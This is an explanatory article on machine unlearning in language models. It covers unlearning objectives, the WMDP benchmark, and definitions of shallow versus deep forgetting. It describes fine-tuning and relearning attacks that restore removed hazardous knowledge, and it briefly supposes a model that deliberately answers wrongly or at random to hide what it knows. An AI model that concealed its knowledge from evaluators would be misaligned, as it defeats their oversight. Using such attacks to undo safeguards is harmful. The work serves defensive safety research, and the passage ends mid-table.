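# Shallow and deep forgetting in large language models

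## How unlearning works and how it is tested

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge or behaviour and keeps the rest. A large language model is a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers set the weights by training the network to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in an enormous body of text. Grammar, chemistry and private addresses all end up in the same weights, and nobody can find and delete the number that holds a given address. Unlearning tries to remove such information by training the model further.

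Privacy law was the first motivation for unlearning. The European Union's GDPR and California's CCPA let people demand the deletion of their data, but deleting a record from a database does not remove it from a model that has memorised it. *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022) proposed making a model forget such text after training, whereas earlier work had cleaned the data and retrained the model. Memorised books raise a similar problem for copyright. Concerns have since widened to include hazardous knowledge, chiefly in biology and computer security, and harmful tendencies, such as flattering users and endorsing whatever they already think.

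Some of these aims are easier to achieve than others. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) consider privacy the most viable use, because a developer can identify the records to remove. A capability is harder to separate from other knowledge, since much of what would help someone misuse chemistry is also useful to honest chemists. A model may also rebuild a deleted procedure from harmless facts it still holds.

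Most developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but the knowledge remains in the model, and users can still reach it if they find a prompt that gets around the refusal. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) argued for unlearning because a model that lacks the knowledge cannot reveal it, even to a user who gets past its refusals.

Unlearning has to be more robust when a model's weights are published. A company that serves a model from its own machines can filter requests or replace the model later, but it can do neither for copies people have downloaded. *RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) stresses that nobody can patch a weak edit after release. Anyone who downloads the model can also fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on a small set of texts. Companies that sell fine-tuning through an online interface face a similar problem. Brief fine-tuning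 often brings unlearned knowledge back, so a test has to do more than ask the unlearned model questions.

### The objective

Unlearning methods usually work from two collections of text. The forget set holds examples of what the model should lose. The retain set holds benign examples, usually from the same domain, on which the model should stay unchanged. Damage to anything the model should keep is disruption. Xu, Du and colleagues, in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning*, give the usual objective as

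$$\min_\theta \; -\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_f}[\ell(x;\theta)] \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_r}[\ell(x;\theta)]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $D_f$ and $D_r$ for the forget and retain sets, and $\ell(x;\theta)$ for the loss, which is large when the model assigns the text $x$ a low probability. The minus sign makes training push the loss up on the forget set while the second term holds it down on the retain set. The number $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate between the two.

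In principle, the perfect way to unlearn a forget set is to retrain the model from scratch without it, which produces the never-trained reference. Xu and colleagues call unlearning "exact" only if its outcome is statistically indistinguishable from that reference. Retraining a modern language model costs far too much, so nearly all the work is approximate and post hoc, meaning it starts from a model that has already learned the material.

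### Gradient ascent, NPO and RMU

Ordinary training is gradient descent: it computes how the loss responds to each weight and moves the weights so that the loss falls. Gradient ascent moves them the other way on the forget set, in the hope of reversing what training did there. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, write it as minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

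where $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to the continuation $y$ after the prompt $x$. The method is crude, and *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) still counts it among the most widely adopted. Its weakness is that the logarithm has no floor. Zhang and colleagues show with a toy classifier that an example which the model has already stopped predicting goes on pushing the weights with undiminished force. In their language-model runs the model's general usefulness soon dropped to zero and its output turned to gibberish, an outcome that they call catastrophic collapse.

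Their remedy, negative preference optimization (NPO), makes the push fade as it succeeds. It descends from direct preference optimization, a way of training on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. NPO drops the preferred answer and treats the forget set as a pile of rejected ones:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

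Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the original model and $\beta$ is a positive constant. The gradient is the same as in gradient ascent, except that each example is multiplied by a weight, $2\pi_\theta^\beta/(\pi_\theta^\beta+\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^\beta)$. The weight starts at 1 because the two models are initially identical. With $\beta=1$, it falls to about 0.18 when the text has become ten times less probable, and to about 0.02 when it has become a hundred times less probable. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the weight approaches 1 for every example and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

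Zhang and colleagues tested NPO on TOFU, a dataset of invented biographies of 200 authors. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on the biographies and then tried to make it forget some of them. A reference model never trained on those biographies is easy to make in this setup, because it only requires repeating the fine-tuning without them. When the task was to forget a tenth of the authors, NPO with a retain term was the only method compared that kept the model useful and also gave answers that a statistical test could not distinguish from the reference model's. No reference is this easy to make for knowledge from a model's original training, so testers have to use less direct measures.

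Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues introduced together with their benchmark, leaves the output probabilities alone and works inside the network. As a model processes text, every layer produces a hidden state for each token, a long list of numbers that it hands to the next layer. RMU picks one layer and pushes its hidden states on forget-set text towards a random vector:

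$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{x\in D_f}\left[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t\in x}\lVert h_\theta(t)-c\,u\rVert^2\right]$$

In this formula, $h_\theta(t)$ is the hidden state at token $t$, $|x|$ is the number of tokens, $u$ is a fixed random unit vector, and $c$ is a constant that scales it up. Li and colleagues found that later layers cannot process unusually large activations from an early layer. A second term penalises any change in the hidden states on the retain set. In practice, Li and colleagues update only the chosen layer and the two before it. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) still describes RMU as one of the most widely used methods.

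The choice of retain set affects both how well unlearning works and how precise it is. Li and colleagues had assembled benign texts on biology and computing, but RMU worked better with WikiText, a general collection of Wikipedia articles, because training on a retain set too close to the forget set restored the removed material. Unlearning with WikiText was less precise, however. The model largely kept its scores in college biology, but its scores in virology and computer security fell heavily. Sondej and colleagues instead match the retain set to the forget set as closely as they can. For a harmful tendency, they pair each forget example with a benign one that has the same prompt or context, so that the main difference between the two is the behaviour itself.

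### What one update does to a layer

Much of a language model consists of linear layers. Such a layer is a matrix $W$ that turns an input vector $a$, the input activation, into the output $Wa$. During training the network also computes, for each token, an output gradient $g$: how the loss would respond to a small change in each number of that output. Sondej and colleagues build their analysis on the fact that the weight update is a sum of products of the two. Leaving aside sign and step size,

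$$\Delta W = \sum_t g_t \otimes a_t$$

The symbol $\otimes$ denotes the outer product, a matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the $i$-th number of $g_t$ times the $j$-th number of $a_t$. Gradient ascent, NPO and RMU produce different output gradients, but in all three the input activations come from the forget text.

The update shifts the layer's output for a later input $a'$ by $\sum_t g_t\,(a_t\cdot a')$, where the dot product $a_t\cdot a'$ measures how far the new input points the same way as an old one. An input perpendicular to every activation in the forget set produces the same output as before. If a harmless sentence's activations overlap with those of the forget set, the update changes the layer's output for that sentence too, which is one way disruption arises.

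### Principal components

Describing where activations overlap requires describing the directions in which they lie. Each activation is a point in a space of thousands of dimensions, and a dataset's activations form a cloud of such points. A three-dimensional cloud shaped like a baguette, for example, is long in one direction, much narrower in a second and flattest in the third. Those three perpendicular axes are its principal components. The variance along an axis is the average squared distance of the points from the centre, measured along that axis. If the variances are 90, 9 and 1, the long axis accounts for 90 per cent of the total variance, and a point's position along that axis is enough to locate it fairly well.

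The same procedure works in thousands of dimensions. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to activations from Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta. The components are ordered from highest variance to lowest, $\sigma_1^2\ge\sigma_2^2\ge\dots\ge\sigma_d^2$, so the leading components are the high-variance directions and the late ones are the low-variance directions. Variance measures only how spread out the points are, so a direction along which they hardly differ may still carry the one detail that separates two of them.

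### Measuring forgetting and disruption

The standard test for hazardous knowledge is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP. The published edition of *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) contains 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. Each offers four answers, so guessing scores 25 per cent. To avoid publishing dangerous knowledge itself, the question writers asked about its precursors, its components and closely related topics, and they removed items that experts flagged as sensitive. Li and colleagues take a low score as a sign that a model probably lacks the knowledge needed for misuse, but they note that a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows.

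The benchmark also supplies forget sets, which consist of research papers for biology and material from GitHub, a code-sharing site, for cybersecurity. In Li and colleagues' main test, RMU lowered the score of Zephyr-7B, a small open chat model, from 63.7 to 31.2 per cent on the biosecurity questions and from 44.0 to 28.2 per cent on cybersecurity. On MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, the model's score fell only from 58.1 to 57.1 per cent. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) uses the same setup, with the WMDP texts as the forget set, WikiText as the retain set and MMLU as the check on what remains.

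A forgetting score is hard to interpret without a measure of how much unlearning disrupted the model's other abilities. In the same comparison, LLMU, an earlier method built on gradient ascent, lowered Zephyr's biosecurity score by only four points but cut its rating on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, from 7.33 to 1.00. Sondej and colleagues therefore set the same limit on disruption for every method. They measure the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and unlearned models' next-token predictions on 128 passages of WikiText, which is zero when the predictions are identical, and stop training once it exceeds 0.01. To measure forgetting, they track the probability that the model gives to each token of the correct answer, which reveals changes too small to alter its choice on a multiple-choice question.

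### Two kinds of attacker

Whether a model counts as having forgotten something also depends on the attacker's access. An attacker with text-only access can type prompts and read replies. The relevant test for this attacker is the few-shot attack, which puts worked examples of the unwanted content in the prompt before the real question and leaves the weights unchanged. Sondej and colleagues use five or ten examples. They do not test jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, because they never trained their models to refuse.

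An attacker with access to the weights can run a relearning attack, fine-tuning the unlearned model to bring back what the developer removed. With low-rank adaptation (LoRA), this need not take much hardware. A LoRA adapter leaves the original matrix $W_0$ frozen and learns a correction $\Delta W = BA$, where $B$ is tall and thin and $A$ is short and wide. For a matrix with $n_{\mathrm{in}}$ inputs and $n_{\mathrm{out}}$ outputs, an adapter of inner width $r$ has $r(n_{\mathrm{in}}+n_{\mathrm{out}})$ trainable parameters (*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, 2023). For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and $r=8$, that is 65,536 parameters instead of nearly 17 million. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, *LoRA* (2021) reports a ten-thousandfold reduction in trainable parameters. Because the original weights don't change, the adapter can also be removed, and some unlearning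 methods use this.

If the attacker fine-tunes on the same questions that the tester then asks, a good score proves only that the model can learn. Careful tests therefore use separate material for the attack and the evaluation. Xiao and colleagues unlearn the whole forget set, fine-tune on 80 per cent of it and measure accuracy on the other 20 per cent. They divide the facts so that one part reveals as little as possible about the other. Any accuracy that returns on the 20 per cent is held-out recovery. Sondej and colleagues also separate the attacker's texts from the evaluation questions. They run the attack for ten passes over its data and record the unlearned model's worst result during that time, assuming that a real attacker would stop when the attack was working best.

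## What "shallow" and "deep" forgetting mean

A relearning attack tests whether unlearning removed knowledge or only made it harder to access. Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher at MIT, argued for removing it in a 2023 online post. He noted that developers kept finding their models were good at things they had tried to make them bad at. He wanted models in high-stakes jobs to know what the job requires and little else, and he called this narrowing "scoping". A developer can scope a model actively, by listing unwanted abilities and removing them, as unlearning with a forget set does, or passively, by listing the wanted abilities and letting the model forget everything else. Casper favored scoping mainly because it might remove dangers nobody had anticipated.

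He doubted that ordinary fine-tuning could do this. Fine-tuning rewards or penalises what a model outputs, so it has little effect on knowledge that the model holds but doesn't show. In the research he collected, large models tended to retain what they had learned in their original training, and fine-tuning left most of their internal mechanisms in place. In one experiment, ten training examples were enough to undo a model's safety training. He expected unlearning methods based on fine-tuning, such as gradient ascent, to have limited success for the same reasons.

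Casper used "deep" to describe techniques that work on a model's mechanisms and not only on its behaviour. His candidates included editing or removing the parts of the network that hold a piece of knowledge, and adversarial training that disturbs the hidden states instead of the prompt. He also recommended curating the training data so that the model never learns the material. He said forgetting should survive testing in a rarely used language, jailbreaks, fine-tuning on a little data, relevant papers placed in the prompt, and attempts to read the knowledge out of the hidden states. A good method would also have to preserve wanted abilities and work better than the simpler alternative of telling an unmodified model to pretend ignorance.

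Comments under the post raised difficulties that remain. One reader objected that Casper's division into facts and tendencies left out skills such as programming, which are more than lists of facts. The post now includes skills. Another suggested testing methods on fictional worlds, which are harmless and fairly self-contained. The reply was that self-containment may be a flaw in a test, because dangerous biology is connected to the rest of biology. Some feared that a model ignorant of harm would fail to recognise it. One of them preferred to keep harmful text in the training data and label it, so that the model learns to tell good behaviour from bad and the developer can ask for the good. The most probing comment concerned hazardous knowledge that a model assembles from many individually harmless texts. This case is harder than one where the hazard is in identifiable documents, which a developer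 could delete before training. The commenter complained that most academic work on unlearning did not address the harder case.

### Depth as the cost of restoring what was lost

Casper uses "deep" to describe a technique, but it is more useful to define depth by the work needed to restore the knowledge. Forgetting is shallow if it changes what the model says but leaves the knowledge easy to restore, and deep if restoring the knowledge takes about as much work as teaching it to a model that never had it. The technique alone doesn't determine the depth. An edit to a network's internal mechanisms may be easy to undo, while filtering the training data requires no understanding of those mechanisms and leaves no knowledge to restore.

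To make this exact, let $T(M)$ be the smallest amount of training that brings a model $M$ within a chosen margin of the original model's score on the forgotten items. The relative cost of restoration is then

$$\rho=\frac{T(M_{\mathrm{unlearned}})}{T(M_{\mathrm{never}})}$$

where $M_{\mathrm{never}}$ is the never-trained reference. Suppose the reference needs 2,000 training steps to learn a set of facts. If the unlearned model needs 40, then $\rho=0.02$ and the forgetting is shallow. If it needs 1,900, then $\rho=0.95$ and the forgetting is deep. No natural line runs between the two, so depth is a matter of degree.

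The idea is older than unlearning in language models. Barez and colleagues note that early work on vision models often tracked how long a model took to relearn a task, as a clue to the depth of unlearning. *CovarNav* (2023) credits Chundawat and colleagues with the Anamnesis Index, which divides the relearning time of the unlearned model by that of a model trained from scratch on the retained data. According to the survey *Machine Unlearning* (2024), a value near 1 indicates effective unlearning, and a value far below 1 suggests that information remains. The survey explains that the index measures the time to come within a margin of the old accuracy because counting training rounds until full recovery can mislead.

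A ratio far above 1 is no better than a ratio of 1. According to *CovarNav*, it may mean that unlearning changed the weights enough to be obvious to anyone. A model with randomly scrambled weights would be very hard to restore but also useless, so $\rho$ is meaningful only when disruption is low.

It also matters how relearning effort is measured. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) criticises earlier work for timing relearning in seconds, which reveals little about how the learning proceeds. Training steps, examples and total computation are better units, though they can give different results. Which is most relevant depends on the attacker, who might have a large computer but only twenty relevant documents, or a library of documents but only a laptop.

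The word "smallest" creates a harder problem, because $T(M)$ refers to the best possible attack and nobody can try every attack. A test can show that $T(M)$ is at most a certain value, but it cannot show that no other attack would give a lower one. Claims of shallow forgetting are therefore much easier to establish than claims of deep forgetting.

The meaning of a result also depends on the attacker's training data. If the attacker trains on the forgotten facts, even the reference model that never saw them will learn them eventually, so the tester has to compare how quickly the two models learn. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), the attacker instead fine-tunes on a separate, benign dataset, and forgotten content can still return. A model that was never trained on somebody's date of birth cannot learn it from texts that neither mention nor imply it. If an unlearned model starts giving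 the right date after fine-tuning on such texts, the date was still in its weights.

### Deep in other senses

Several research groups use "deep" to mean something other than how much effort it takes to restore what a model has forgotten, so a method that is deep by their definitions can still be shallow by the one used here.

Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, are concerned with deduction. Their example is the fact that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. A model may lose that sentence and still know that Camila's husband is Xavier Ross and that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross, from which anyone can work out the rest. Let $\mathcal{K}$ be the facts that the model knew before unlearning, $U$ the facts it lost, and $\mathcal{R}$ a set of logical rules. The deductive closure $\Omega(\mathcal{K}\setminus U,\mathcal{R})$ contains the remaining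 facts and everything the rules derive from them. Wu and colleagues say that a method deeply unlearns a fact $k$ if

$$k\notin\Omega(\mathcal{K}\setminus U,\mathcal{R}).$$

To block the deduction in the example, the model has to lose the target and at least one of the two supporting facts. A set of losses that blocks every deduction, with no fact in it to spare, is a minimal deep unlearning set, and a target usually has several. Wu and colleagues pick the set $U^*$ that the method came closest to removing and calculate

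$$\text{recall}=\frac{|U\cap U^*|}{|U^*|},\qquad \text{accuracy}=\frac{|(\mathcal{K}\setminus U^*)\setminus U|}{|\mathcal{K}\setminus U^*|}.$$

Recall is the share of the facts needing removal that the model forgot, and accuracy is the share of all other facts that it kept. If recall is below 1, there is still some way to recover the target fact.

Real databases of facts were too incomplete for such a test. Wu and colleagues found entries that recorded country A as a neighbour of country B but not the reverse. They therefore invented a family network of 100 people across four generations, with 400 family relationships, 300 biographical facts and 48 rules, and fine-tuned four models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on it. They then tried to unlearn 55 family facts, one at a time, using four methods: gradient ascent, NPO, and two that first overtrain a copy of the model on the target and then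 steer away from that copy.

Gradient ascent could remove a target fact alone with little damage. Preventing the model from deducing that fact from others was much harder, since it could require removing more than ten facts. No method reached 0.8 on both recall and accuracy with any of the models. When recall was at least 0.8, the best average accuracy was 0.77, for gradient ascent on Llama 2 7B, which means the model lost almost a quarter of the other facts it had learned about the families when it forgot one relationship. Most of the damage was to closely related facts. On the two Llama models, gradient ascent preserved more than 80 per cent of the biographical facts but only about 60 per cent of the family relationships. Larger models did better than small ones, and Wu and colleagues suggest this may be because they better capture how the facts are related.

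These scores come from asking the model questions. They measure whether its remaining answers imply the target, but not how much fine-tuning would restore the lost answers. A method could score 1 on both measures and still be shallow if a few training steps brought back all the blocked facts.

In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) call forgetting superficial if a model stops giving one phrasing of an unwanted answer but keeps equivalent ones, and deep if it loses every reasonable paraphrase too. For each of 40 unsafe prompts, they wrote two phrasings of a compliant answer and one refusal. They trained Llama 3.2 3B on the three kinds of answer, one after another, in each of the six possible orders, and then used gradient ascent to unlearn one of the compliant phrasings. In four of the orders, only that phrasing became less likely.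 In the other two, the paraphrase also became less likely, and both ended up less likely than the refusal.

All six runs used the same method and data, so the difference came from the order in which the model had learned the material. Someone who downloads a model usually doesn't know that order. Larger experiments by Yu and colleagues also found that order mattered, with forgetting usually slowest when unlearning came right after the model had learned the forget set. Losing the paraphrases is a reasonable minimum requirement, since a model that keeps them has clearly not forgotten. But it is weak evidence that the knowledge is hard to recover, because a model can suppress many phrasings and still keep the knowledge they share.

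Other researchers use "depth" to mean position in the network. The last layers turn hidden states into words, so a method that changed only those layers could keep a model from expressing what it had learned while the earlier layers worked exactly as before. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (2026) cites evaluations in which methods that looked successful by accuracy or output probabilities either left the internal representations close to the original model's or destroyed them. Unchanged representations are a good reason to expect that a little training would restore the knowledge, but changed representations are weaker evidence that the forgetting will last. RMU, for example, edits layers well before the output, but only a relearning attack can show whether its forgetting lasts.

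In research on safety training, depth is measured in tokens instead of layers. Safety training is shallow in this sense when it changes only the opening words of a reply. The model learns to begin with an apology, but if a reply begins some other way, the rest is much the same as it would have been before the training. Deeper safety training affects the whole reply, which makes refusals harder to bypass, but the model may still know everything it refuses to say.

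The strictest meaning is that the weights $\theta$ contain no information about the forget set $D_f$ beyond what the retain set $D_r$ already reveals. Formally, $I(D_f;\theta\mid D_r)=0$, where $I$ is mutual information (how much one thing reveals about another). No attack could then recover a forgotten detail that the retained data do not imply. This is stricter than requiring that the information be hard to restore, because information that is very hard to extract may still be present. It also cannot be tested directly, since failing to extract information does not prove its absence.

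### Four hard cases

Whether a model in the table has forgotten depends on the definition. "Yes" means the model has forgotten under that definition. The table leaves out the sense that counts output tokens, because that sense is about refusals rather than knowledge.

| Model | Restoration cost | Deduction | Paraphrases | Inner layers | No information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only with a password | No | Yes, if related facts are locked too | Yes | Depends on the lock | No |
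| Emits junk on the topic | Only if relearning is slow | Yes, if related facts turn to junk too | Yes | Yes, if hidden states changed | Only if the weights hold nothing |
| Lost a fact, but can derive it from chemistry it keeps | Yes | No | Yes, unless it may reason | Depends on the edit | Yes, given the retained data |
| Lacks a fact, but learns fast | Yes | Yes, if it cannot deduce it | Yes | Depends on the edit | Yes |

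The locked model passes any test whose questions omit the password. Wu and colleagues' definition concerns the facts a model holds, and the locked model holds them all. In practice, though, they count a fact as lost when the model stops answering the question about it, so their measure would count the locked facts as lost. Someone who knows the password can restore the facts with no effort, and since $T(M)$ refers to the best possible attack, the forgetting is as shallow as it can be. If the password were long and everybody had lost it, an attacker would have to fine-tune the model. If that proved as slow as teaching a new model, the forgetting would be deep as measured by effort, even though the information remained in the weights. That would be good enough for most purposes, but a court that had ordered the information deleted might not accept it.

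Junk output is harder to judge, because it looks the same whether or not the knowledge is gone. RMU, which misdirects hidden states, can produce it. Barez and colleagues cite an analysis that attributes a significant part of RMU's effect to noise that enters the hidden states when the model detects a hazardous context, rather than to removal of the knowledge. Such a model must still be able to recognise the topic to inject noise in the right places. An attacker may then only need to train away the noise, which should take much less work than teaching the model virology.

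A commenter on Casper's post suggested a partial remedy for misleading scores on four-choice questions. A model would get full marks for answering 25 per cent correctly and lose marks for scoring above or below that, because scoring worse than chance requires some knowledge of the right answers. This rule would catch a model that deliberately chooses wrong answers, but not one that hides its knowledge by answering at random. To detect hidden knowledge more generally, the commenter suggested training a simple classifier to read the correct answer from the model's activations.

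Deep forgetting does not guarantee safety, and the clearest example is a model that can derive the fact it lost. Suppose the weights no longer store a certain reaction, but the model knows enough general chemistry to work it out. The never-trained reference can work it out too. Restoring the fact takes no effort in either model, so the stored fact is deeply forgotten under the definition that compares this effort. Wu and colleagues would say the model has not deeply unlearned the fact, and a developer who wanted the capability gone would agree. The effort-based definition can handle this case if the supporting chemistry is added to the forget set. The right reference is then a model that never learned that chemistry either, and the unlearned model no longer meets the definition of deep forgetting.

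Dividing by the reference's learning time corrects for fast learners. A capable model may memorise a telephone number after a reading or two, whether or not it knew the number before, so relearning time alone would make its forgetting look shallow. The ratio corrects for this because the reference learns equally fast. Where no reference exists, the tester can measure held-out recovery by fine-tuning the model on some of the forgotten telephone numbers and asking for others. Even a fast learner cannot infer an arbitrary number from the others. Facts that follow a pattern make a worse test because a good learner can guess the held-out ones.

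### Could a capable model rebuild what it lost?

The chemistry case illustrates the main objection to unlearning as a safety measure. Barez and colleagues distinguish knowledge, which is often a localised fact or pattern, from a capability, which arises when a model combines many pieces of knowledge, possibly from different fields. A capability may therefore not correspond to any list of dangerous facts that a developer could write. Their example is a model that reconstructs security exploits by combining basic programming concepts. Removing one route to a harmful chemical could also lead a model to another route that is harder to detect. Removing more knowledge is also risky because a model that no longer understands security vulnerabilities may fail to notice them in the code it writes.

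Barez and colleagues argue this mostly in principle and with hypothetical examples, and do not measure how often an unlearned model rebuilds a dangerous capability. The family-tree experiments demonstrate the mechanism, but deducing who someone's nephew is takes one or two steps under known rules, whereas inventing a synthesis route takes many uncertain steps. Some of the necessary details may come only from laboratory experience.

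This suggests one limit to the objection, which is that general principles do not imply every useful fact. A model cannot work out a private address from chemistry, and a working procedure may depend on details found by trial and error. Making a model forget those details could still slow an attacker down, even if the model understood the theory perfectly. How much depends on the field and on how well the model reasons, and a stronger model will presumably need fewer of the details.

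A more direct answer is to remove the supporting facts together with the target. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) try this on the characters of Harry Potter in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*. Removing the statement that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings is not enough to make a model forget it, because the model can still infer it from who their parents are. Their method first searches for chains of facts that connect the two names, by querying the model about related people and by looking for names that appear in its hidden states but not in its replies. A language model then filters out the chains that don't imply the target. From the remaining chains, the method selects the set of facts with the lowest total weight that breaks every one, where a fact has more weight the more confident the model is of it. Any existing unlearning algorithm can then remove those facts.

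Wang and colleagues tested this on 100 target facts and scored each version of the model on how thoroughly unlearning had broken the supporting chains. The score is 0 for the original model and 1 when every chain is fully broken, and it is negative if the model becomes more confident of the supporting facts. On Gemma 4 31B, NPO with a retain term scored 0.387 when it unlearned only the targets. Unlearning every supporting fact raised the score to 0.999, but the model then gave its old answers to only 20 per cent of questions about neighbouring facts. Unlearning the minimum cut scored 0.583 and preserved 84 per cent of those answers. It did better on Qwen3.5 27B, where it scored 0.883 and preserved 89 per cent.

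The result is only a partial answer. The search can cut only the chains it finds, and it found supporting chains for 93 per cent of the targets on Gemma. When Wang and colleagues went from 50 targets to 200 on Qwen, the average score across five unlearning methods fell from 0.99 to 0.73. Hazardous subjects contain far more than 200 facts, and nobody has fully mapped how those facts support one another. The score is also based on multiple-choice answers, and a single wrong answer counts a chain as fully broken. It does not show whether brief fine-tuning would restore the missing links.

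In another reply, a commenter on Casper's post accepted that the model will sometimes rebuild what it lost, but argued that removing the identifiable hazardous documents would still help. The model would then have to reason its way to the answer step by step, and written reasoning is easier to monitor than recall. This works for a company that runs the model on its own machines and can read what it writes, but not for a copy that somebody has downloaded.

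The objection also applies to a model that never saw the hazardous material. If that model can derive a dangerous procedure from ordinary chemistry, filtering the training data would not have prevented this either. Reconstruction therefore limits what even perfectly deep forgetting can achieve, but it doesn't make deep forgetting impossible. Barez and colleagues recommend developing other ways to control capabilities.

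## Evidence that existing methods hide knowledge rather than remove it

Existing methods rarely remove knowledge deeply enough for the limits of deep forgetting to matter. In most published tests, knowledge that a model seemed to have lost came back after a little fine-tuning, and sometimes without any training.

An early example was Who's Harry Potter, a model that Eldan and Russinovich made in 2023 by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on Harry Potter text in which they had replaced the terms particular to the series with generic ones. They measured the result with a Familiarity score, in which GPT-4 rates how well the model's continuations of passages about Harry Potter fit the books. The unlearned model scored 77 per cent lower than the original.

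Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, examined the same model more closely. Translating the prompts into Spanish or Russian did not restore the knowledge, and jailbreaks restored only a little. But the unlearned model did slightly better than the original on short trivia questions. They also trained simple classifiers, known as probes, to read answers from the hidden states. On easy two-choice questions, the probes worked equally well on both models. Lynch and colleagues suspect that Familiarity unfairly favors the method, because a high score requires the terms that the training had taught the model to avoid. The model had also become less familiar with English mythology, which it was not meant to forget.

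Lynch and colleagues then fine-tuned the unlearned model on 8,000 sentences from the first three books, about a tenth of the series, and its Familiarity rose close to the original's. But Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* that those books directly answer some of the test prompts, such as one about who Harry's friends are. The fine-tuning may therefore have taught the model some of its answers instead of restoring them.

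### Telling restored knowledge from new knowledge

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, test whether unlearning hides knowledge or removes it by measuring held-out recovery. They unlearn a set of facts that reveal almost nothing about one another, divide the facts into five groups, fine-tune the model on four groups and test it on the fifth. For example, knowing the year Pac-Man came out doesn't help anyone work out when Juan Carlos became King of Spain. If training on the first date brings back the second, the model still held the second date and the training only made it more likely to give it.

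Unlike a measurement of relearning time, this test doesn't need a reference model that was never trained on the facts. Because the facts are independent, the attacker can also train for longer, on hundreds of examples, without the risk that an extra example reveals an answer.

Deeb and Roger ran most of their experiments on Llama 3 8B, with 157 questions in each group, so the attacker trained on four groups, or 628 questions. Three of their datasets contain facts that the model had learned in its original training: the dates of 20th-century events, MMLU questions sorted into unrelated subjects, and WMDP questions on biology and cybersecurity. They removed WMDP questions that were duplicates or tested a shared skill, which left only 785 of 3,260. They used plain sentences to unlearn the facts, but multiple-choice questions to retrain and test the model.

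They tried RMU, training on wrong answers, and gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. Their main results include only models that lost at most 5 per cent of their accuracy on the retain set. They define the recovery rate as

$$R=\frac{\text{held-out accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{held-out accuracy of the original model after the same retraining}}$$

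On all three datasets, $R$ was at least 88 per cent for every method.

The formula does not correct for guessing, so it somewhat overstates recovery. Suppose the original model scores 70 per cent on questions with four choices and the unlearned model scores 61.6 per cent, which gives $R=88$ per cent. Subtracting the 25 per cent expected from guessing from both scores leaves 36.6 out of 45, or 81 per cent, so most of the knowledge is still there by either calculation.

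Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until accuracy on the retain set had dropped to 25 per cent, and retraining still restored high accuracy on the forgotten dates. This suggests that the knowledge did not survive merely because the unlearning was kept gentle to preserve the model's other abilities.

The result also depends on whether the facts were independent. To check this, Deeb and Roger invented a list of people and birth years, took a model that had never seen the list, and trained it on four-fifths of the entries. Its best accuracy on the remaining fifth was 31.2 per cent, not far above guessing. They could not run the same check on the historical dates, because it would require a model that had never been trained on them. A model might work out some of those dates from other history it still knows. That is harder when the choices are close together, as in the question about Juan Carlos,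 which offers 1971, 1973, 1975 and 1978.

The test can also miss knowledge that is still there. If a model hid each fact in a different way, training it to reveal some would not reveal the rest. To check the test, Deeb and Roger built a model that they knew was hiding knowledge. They first taught it birthdays by training only the earlier half of its layers. They then trained only the later half to hide some people's birthdays while still giving other people's, which left the stored knowledge untouched. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell to 35 per cent, and retraining soon raised it to 83 per cent. The test therefore worked on this model, but it might miss knowledge hidden in ways that nobody has built on purpose.

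### Recovery from harmless text

An attacker may not have the forgotten facts to train on, so Hu and colleagues tested how much could be recovered from less revealing text. In one experiment, they made a model unlearn Harry Potter text, then fine-tuned it on excerpts with every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger" removed, and it began to name Hermione again. In another, they made a model unlearn TOFU's fictional authors, then recovered certain book titles by training it on questions that never mentioned them.

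In both experiments, relearning recovered the missing words more than 70 per cent of the time if the unlearning had been brief. Longer unlearning made them harder to recover. Longer relearning did not always help the attacker, and on the invented authors the success rate fell after about 40 steps.

For hazardous knowledge, Hu and colleagues generated paragraphs of general background from public articles and checked that none of them answered a test question. They fine-tuned unlearned models on these paragraphs and asked them 70 WMDP questions without the answer choices. GPT-4 rated the replies from 1 to 10. The average rating was 1.27 after gradient ascent and 6.2 after relearning. In a separate comparison on Zephyr-7B, they used a LoRA adapter for the unlearning:

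| Method | After unlearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 1.67 | 5.2 |
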